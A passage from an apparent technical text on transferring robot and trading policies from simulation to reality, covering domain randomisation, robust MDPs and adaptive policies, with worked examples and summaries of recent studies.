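V̄_sim is the average value of the next state under the simulator's transitions, and V̄_real is the average under the real ones. In both, a state's value is the simulator's estimate of the reward π would collect from that state onwards. An error in the transition model affects this sum only if it changes the average value of the next state.

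Suppose a puck that misses the target falls off the left side of the simulated table but the right side of the real one. The total variation distance for that transition is 1, the largest possible. But if the reward is −1 per step wherever the puck lands, the average return is the same in both cases, so the error is harmless and not worth correcting.

How much detail a simulator needs depends on the reward and the policy. If someone adds a tray on the right that earns a bonus, the previously harmless error becomes decisive. A constant deceleration of 1.10 is enough detail to predict where a puck struck at 1 metre a second will stop, but not once training leads the policy to use faster strikes.

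*Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026) describes a method from Zhu and colleagues that repeatedly adjusts the simulator's parameters while the policy trains. The simulator only has to be accurate enough to approximate the value of a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve. This saves effort on details that don't matter to that policy, but it risks locking training into it, because a simulator that is accurate around one policy may still underrate a very different, better one.

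## How can a policy be trained to withstand the errors that remain?

Even after calibration, an engineer usually knows only a range for a tabletop's friction, and the policy has to work wherever the true value lies in that range. The table gives invented rewards for three policies at three levels of friction.

| Policy | Low friction | Middle friction | High friction | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
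| A | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An engineer who trains only at the middle friction value, because it is the best estimate, ends up with A. Training equally often at all three levels favours B, which has the highest average reward. Training for the worst case favours C, whose lowest reward is higher than A's or B's. Compared with A, C earns 4 points less if the friction turns out to be in the middle and 4 points more if it is low.

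Worst-case reasoning can favour B instead of C if the engineer tries to limit how far a policy falls short of the best one at each level of friction. B is never more than 2 points short, while C is 4 points short at medium friction and A is 7 points short at low friction.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared training for the best estimate, the average and the worst case, measuring the worst case by shortfall. They chose systems simple enough to analyse exactly, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise. In one example, an uncontrolled disturbance grows by 5% per step, but the engineer estimates 1%. Because the objective penalises control heavily, a controller designed for that estimate removes only 4.24% of the disturbance per step. The engineer expects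 the disturbance to shrink by about 3% per step, but it grows by 0.8% per step without limit. A controller designed for the top of a range that includes 5% would stop the growth.

More data reduces the need for this caution. As the number of experiments grows, controllers designed for the best estimate or for the average approach the ideal at the fastest possible rate, up to a constant factor. The proven guarantee for worst-case controllers is weaker. In simulations repeated 500 times, the average and worst-case controllers both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than the best-estimate controller. With more data, the average controller improved faster than the worst-case one. These results assume that the equations are right and only their parameter values are uncertain.

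### Domain randomisation

Training for the average is called *domain randomisation*:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the simulator's uncertain parameters, such as friction, mass and motor delay.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one value for each parameter.
3. Run the policy in that version of the simulator and improve it with the rewards it collects.
4. Repeat with new values.

If ξ stands for one set of values, training searches for the policy with the highest

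average, over the distribution of ξ, of J_ξ(π)

where J_ξ(π) is the policy's value in that version. The 2021 review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes this as protection against overfitting to a single simulation.

In 2016 Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine used varied synthetic images to train a controller that flew a real drone indoors. In 2018 OpenAI varied the simulated physics and images used to train a robot hand to turn objects. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) reports that a policy trained with varied lighting, backgrounds and gates flew a real drone without further training. Under familiar lighting, it did as well as a policy trained on real data. Varying the lighting helped most, and varying the gates' shape helped least.

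Engineers often choose by hand how widely to vary the simulator's parameters. For the humanoid robot TOCABI, the standard baseline in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied friction and mass by up to 40%, motor strength by up to 20%, and delay between 0 and 10 milliseconds. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of values can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter. It recommends calibrating the simulator first, then varying only what remains uncertain.

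An automatic method from OpenAI's later work on the robot hand starts with a narrow range for each simulator parameter and widens it when the policy performs well enough, so the policy learns from easier versions first. But the final width depends on what the policy can handle, not on how uncertain the engineer is about the parameter's true value.

Recordings of the real system can also determine the ranges. The method that Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse fits a normal distribution over the parameters by maximising

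sum, over the recorded transitions, of ln( average over ξ of P_ξ(s′ | s, a) )

P_ξ is the probability that the simulator with parameters ξ assigns to the next state that actually occurred. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the world and the data can identify it, then with enough data the centre of the distribution provably approaches the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. In the limit, the method becomes ordinary calibration.

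### When the average is good enough

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) examines when a policy trained this way should work in the real world. It assumes that one of M equally likely simulators matches reality and that training finds the policy with the highest average value across them.

Suppose some policy is never more than C points short of the best possible value in any of the M simulators. The trained policy has the highest average value across the simulators, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its total shortfall is at most M·C. No shortfall can be negative, so its shortfall in the one simulator that matches reality is also at most M·C.

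Chen and colleagues then construct a policy with a small C. For a task of H steps, its shortfall grows roughly with √H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. The policy needs memory because it uses what has happened so far to work out which simulator it is in, and the guarantee does not cover policies without memory.

When parameters vary continuously, the guarantee allows a shortfall of C divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one, plus a small term for the remaining difference. If only 2% of draws are close, the first term is 50 times C. *Physical AI* likewise notes that a range that includes the true value is of little use if training rarely draws values near it.

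The theory also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time, so that it can recover from early mistakes. The puck task breaks this condition when the target is out of reach, because the arm can't retrieve the puck after striking it. Suppose the target is 60 cm away and the friction coefficient is between 0.08 and 0.12. Any single strike speed stops the puck inside the circle for at most 46% of that range. A policy with memory could do better by first pushing the puck gently within reach, observing how quickly it slows, and then striking it at the right speed.

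### Training with and without variation

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the parameters of a small drone, trained policies with each parameter varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30%, and tested the policies on real racing drones. The table averages three 12-second flights per policy, along with simulated flights from the same starting positions.

| Variation in training | Reward in simulation | Reward in flight | Gates passed in flight |
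|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 8.1 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 38 or 39 |
| 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 35 or 36 |
| 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 37 |

The policy trained without variation had the highest reward in simulation and by far the lowest in flight. The simulator wrongly ranked it above the 10% policy, which meets the definition of model exploitation. More variation kept reducing the performance gap, from 73 points to 7, but beyond 10% it also reduced the reward in flight. Minimising the gap alone would have selected the slowest of the three policies that could fly the course. Because there were only four settings, the best amount of variation could be something other than 10%.

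Another policy, trained on ranges wide enough to cover both this drone and a larger one, flew both but passed only 31 gates per flight with the small drone. These experiments showed no clear benefit from memory, in contrast to Chen and colleagues' theory. Giving the policy its recent actions or states didn't improve its results in simulation, nor did giving it the true parameters. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training might change this.

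Other recent studies also removed the variation to see what it contributed:

- In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid robot that walks using camera images succeeded in 90% of simulated tests after training with varied lighting and camera positions, and in 41% without either. Varied lighting alone gave 87%.
- In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. It scored an average of 643 after training with this variation and 440 without it.
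- In *AffordSim* (2026), a real robot arm put a banana on a plate in 5 of 10 attempts after training with varied backgrounds, lighting and object positions. It succeeded only once when the positions didn't vary.

The first two results come from simulated tests that varied the same kinds of conditions as the training, so they show robustness to those variations but not to reality. The AffordSim tests used a real robot, but with only ten attempts per setting. They suggest that training should cover somewhat more than the expected range. The banana's position varied within a 10 cm window in the tests, and the robot succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts after training with a 10 cm window, 5 with a 20 cm window, and 4 with a 30 cm window. The wider windows also came with more demonstrations, so the width may not explain the improvement.

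*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) describes a four-legged robot that walked with several gaits after training without domain randomisation. For some design choices, the policy failed even with randomisation. The paper recommends randomising only the parameters that matter, and only when tests in another simulator show a need. A slow gait can tolerate errors that a racing drone can't, so these findings are consistent with the drone results.

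The same procedure could apply outside robotics. A developer could draw a different customer model, error rate and set of error messages for each practice conversation with a customer-service agent. A trading firm could vary the constant in the square-root law of market impact between 0.5 and 1, and sometimes replace the law with another formula.

### Robust Markov decision processes

To train for the worst case, an engineer specifies a set of possible transition models and looks for the policy with the highest

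robust value = lowest J_T(π) over all transition models T in the set

In the falling robot example used to illustrate the simulation lemma, if the uncertainty set allows any chance of falling up to 1% per step, the robust value is 50.25 instead of 100.

Checking every combination of transition probabilities would be hopeless. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to avoid this if the worst case can be chosen independently for each state and action. The calculation then works backwards from later states to earlier ones, much as it does with a known model:

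robust value of an action = reward + γ · (lowest expected robust value of the next state)

Here "lowest" means the lowest over the transition probabilities allowed for that state and action. Taking the minimum separately for each state and action makes the problem manageable but adds pessimism. A real table has one friction coefficient, but the calculation allows friction to be low whenever the arm tries to stop the puck and high whenever the arm needs it to glide.

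When the simulator is a complicated physics engine, researchers can instead train an opponent, a second agent that learns to apply forces that make the first one fail. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method of this kind from Lerrel Pinto and others. The two agents take turns training, so the forces change as the first agent learns to resist them. The opponent's strength needs a limit, because no robot can learn to walk if every push knocks it over. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), even random pushes prevented a two-legged robot from learning to jump.

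### Robust control in economics

Economists face a similar problem when they have a model of the economy but don't fully trust it. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control to this situation, most fully in their 2008 book *Robustness*. In one version of their method, an imaginary opponent can distort the model's probabilities to make a policy look worse, but has to pay for each distortion. The policy's score is

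lowest possible value of [ expected reward under the distorted probabilities + θ · relative entropy ]

Relative entropy measures how far the distorted probabilities are from the original ones, and θ is the price of distorting them. The formula has a simple solution:

score = −θ · ln( average of e^(−reward/θ) )

In the friction example, with each level equally likely, θ = 5 gives B a score of 6.5 and C a score of 6. With θ = 1, the penalty on distortions is smaller, so B's score falls to 5.1 and C becomes the better choice. The score approaches the plain average as θ grows and the worst case as θ nears zero.

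Hansen and Sargent choose the amount of distortion by asking which models the available data could rule out. The shares in the hedging example have an estimated drift of 8% a year and volatility of 16%. Someone with ten years of data who had to decide whether the true drift was 8% or 3% would be wrong about 31% of the time, so a cautious investor should take 3% seriously. If the choice were between 8% and −12%, the error rate would be only about 2%. An investor who keeps every drift with an error rate of at least 10% would consider drifts from about −5% to 21%.

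A bet on the drift in either direction loses money for some values in that range, so a trader who prepares for the worst case doesn't bet on it. The hedging agent that Buehler and colleagues trained on price paths with the drift removed behaves in much the same way.

### Market impact in one direction

A set of possible models should also leave out unrealistic errors. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) applies this to trading agents that learn from historical prices. A large purchase tends to raise the price, but a standard uncertainty set allows the price to move just as far in either direction. The agent then prepares for the unrealistic case in which a purchase lowers the price.

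Suppose there are five possible prices, from highest to lowest. Ma and Huang describe an error as a list of changes to their probabilities. The purchase might move probability from the middle price to the two higher ones, or to the two lower ones:

upward error = (0.05, 0.05, −0.10, 0, 0)

downward error = (0, 0, −0.10, 0.05, 0.05)

Both errors are the same distance from no change, about 0.12, so a set based only on that distance has to include both or neither. Ma and Huang replace it with an ellipse, which includes every error u whose total distance from several chosen points is within a limit β:

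‖u − u₁‖ + ‖u − u₂‖ + … ≤ β

If the two points are "no change" and the upward error, the total is about 0.12 for the upward error and 0.22 for the downward one, so a limit of 0.15 includes the upward error and excludes the downward one. In some versions, the worst case within the ellipse is still easy to calculate, which matters because training has to calculate it constantly.

In tests with real price data and simulated market impact, but no live trading, agents trained this way earned better returns for their risk than agents trained with existing methods and coped better as their orders grew. Ma and Huang acknowledge that a smaller set of models makes excessive caution less likely but doesn't eliminate the risk, because the worst model in the set may still be much worse than the real market.

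### How much caution to use

A policy trained on too wide a range of conditions performs worse because it also has to handle conditions it will never encounter. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that heavy variation can slow training and make policies too cautious, and that it still doesn't guarantee that the real system lies within the chosen ranges.

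Worst-case training can also fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. If the friction coefficient can be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.12, every fixed-speed strike misses the target somewhere in that range. All such strikes therefore have nearly the same worst-case value, whether they succeed for 46% of the range or none of it. Training for the average would favour the strikes that succeed for 46%.

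Fujinami and colleagues use data to calculate a range designed to contain the true parameters with a chosen probability. The range's width shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, so running four times as many halves it. A few real trials at different settings, like those with the racing drone, can then show whether the resulting policy is too fragile or too slow.

### Policies that adapt

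An agent doesn't have to use the same behaviour throughout the range if it can work out which conditions it is in. A well-known method for legged robots, *rapid motor adaptation*, does this in two stages:

1. In a simulator with varied physics, train a policy that receives a short numerical summary of the true conditions, such as friction and load.
2. Train a second network to estimate that summary from the robot's recent movements and commands.

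The real robot has no access to the true values, so it uses the second network's estimate of them. If its feet start to slip, the estimate changes and the policy adjusts its steps. In the friction example, if the robot knew the friction exactly, it could use B at low friction, A at medium friction and C at high friction, and average 8.3 instead of 7.

Later methods often train the two parts together. Cha and colleagues' policy for TOCABI includes a network that compresses recent observations into 24 numbers. During training, another network uses these numbers to reconstruct quantities that the real robot can't measure directly, such as its exact speed and the forces acting on it.

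Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that continuously offer to buy and sell shares, each against a different number of competitors in a simulated market. A separate algorithm then adapts to market changes by adjusting the weight given to each trained policy.

Adaptation works best when real conditions resemble some of those in training. Suppose the simulator varies ordinary friction but leaves out air drag. An adaptive policy that starts with a gentle test push will then repeat the engineer's calibration mistake, and its next strike will be much too weak to reach a distant target.

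### Training on real and simulated data together

Engineers can also include real data in the training itself. For policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, the simplest method minimises

α · (error on simulated data) + (1 − α) · (error on real data)

where α sets the weight of the simulated data. *Physical AI* cites a study of a robot arm and a humanoid in which adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38%. The benefit remained even with 400 real demonstrations. In another study, of robots pushing objects, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too. Mixing the data from the start worked better than training in simulation first and on real data afterwards.

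Imitation learning is also less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit the simulator's errors, because the policy copies demonstrations instead of searching for higher rewards. Simulated demonstrations can still contain errors, but training doesn't push the policy to find more of them. For reinforcement learning, Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that uses a small amount of real data to find where the simulator is inaccurate, then penalises the simulated actions with the largest errors.

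Simulated demonstrations can sometimes replace real ones. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid that had to walk to objects and move them succeeded in 43.3% of real trials after training on 100 simulated demonstrations, and in 46.7% after 100 real ones. With new starting positions, tables and objects, 800 simulated demonstrations gave 69% success, compared with 23% for the 100 real ones. The 800 demonstrations were also more varied, so the second comparison is better evidence of how easily a simulator can supply many varied demonstrations than of the quality of each one.

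### Limits on speed and abruptness

Many simulators are accurate for slow, smooth movements and less accurate for fast or sudden ones. A policy can avoid some of their errors by staying within the accurate part, much as pessimistic methods keep an agent close to familiar data in a learned model. Engineers often subtract a penalty for abrupt commands from the reward:

r̃ = r − c · ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²

Here aₜ is the current command, aₜ₋₁ is the previous one and c sets the size of the penalty. Other methods penalise speed, acceleration or power use, or cap the commands.

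A cap on each movement would help the gripper from the replay example, which swung 10 mm to either side of its target because of a one-step delay. With a 2 mm cap, the same policy swings only 2 mm to either side. In the simulator, though, the capped gripper needs five steps instead of one to cover the 10 mm to the target.

In *AGILE* (2026), humanoid policies often failed during development because they commanded movements that real motors couldn't follow. Varying the simulated physics and penalizing such movements during training solved the problem, and the robots could then stand up and dance. The researchers judged these results by watching the robots and didn't test the two remedies separately on hardware. Such penalties are also less useful when the task requires extreme movements, as sprinting does.

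### Errors that every version shares

All these methods can fail if the same error is present in every version of the simulator. Suppose the friction example also included a policy D that jams the gripper into the puck to trigger the spurious kick described at the start, and scores 9 at every level of friction. D would have the highest average and the highest worst case, so training for either would select it. Training at the middle value would still select A. D would earn nothing on the real table, because the kick doesn't happen there.

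Varying the motor noise and room layouts in Habitat would not stop a simulated robot from sliding along walls. Similarly, if a simulated timeout always means that a payment has failed, varying how often timeouts occur won't teach an agent to check whether the customer has already paid.

Varying the parameters can't make up for a missing equation either. The puck with air drag slows at 6 metres per second squared when its speed is 5 metres per second, and at 1 just before it stops. If an engineer trained a policy on simulated pucks that each had a constant deceleration between 1 and 6, the policy would practise with every deceleration the real puck shows, but never with a puck whose deceleration falls as it slows.

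One remedy is to change the simulator's parameters during an episode. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws new values for joint friction, mass and other properties about every half second, because its simulator models friction with only a simple formula. The researchers found this much more effective than drawing the values once per episode.

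Another approach is to add random forces and delays to represent whatever the simulator leaves out. Cha and colleagues show why this can cover more errors than changing the simulator's parameters. In the equations of motion, changing a parameter has the same effect as adding some torque to the robot's joints, but the simulator's formulas restrict which torques a parameter change can produce. They therefore add torques from a small, untrained neural network, which takes the robot's state as input and gets new random weights every episode. Each set of weights produces a different, consistent error, such as a knee that becomes weaker as it bends.

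They compared this method with ordinary domain randomisation and with simpler random forces, using up to 10 milliseconds of random delay in all three. The speeds below are for policies given a target walking speed of 0.8 metres a second.

| Test | Varied parameters | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without added errors | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Simulation with springs added to the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
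| Simulation with soft, uneven ground and altered feet | 0 of 3 policies lasted a minute | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulation with varied parameters | 94.1% success | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Real robot on a thick gym mat | All policies fell | Some succeeded | All succeeded |

Neither the springs nor the soft ground appeared in training, and the simulators' usual parameters couldn't reproduce them. Simple random forces helped more than varied parameters with these missing effects, but less with wrong parameter values. The random networks helped with both. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the policies trained with varied parameters reached only about half the commanded speed even without added errors. On an ordinary laboratory floor, all three methods worked about equally well on the real robot.

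These tests concern effects that make walking harder and were missing from the simulator. They don't show that random forces prevent a policy from exploiting a simulator error that makes the task easier. Random forces could disrupt an exploit that needs precise timing, but a robot that slides along walls can probably still do so while being pushed. If an engineer knows about such an error but can't remove it completely, varying it may help. For example, the simulator could allow sliding in only half of the episodes, so that the policy also has to learn to turn away from a wall when the robot gets stuck.
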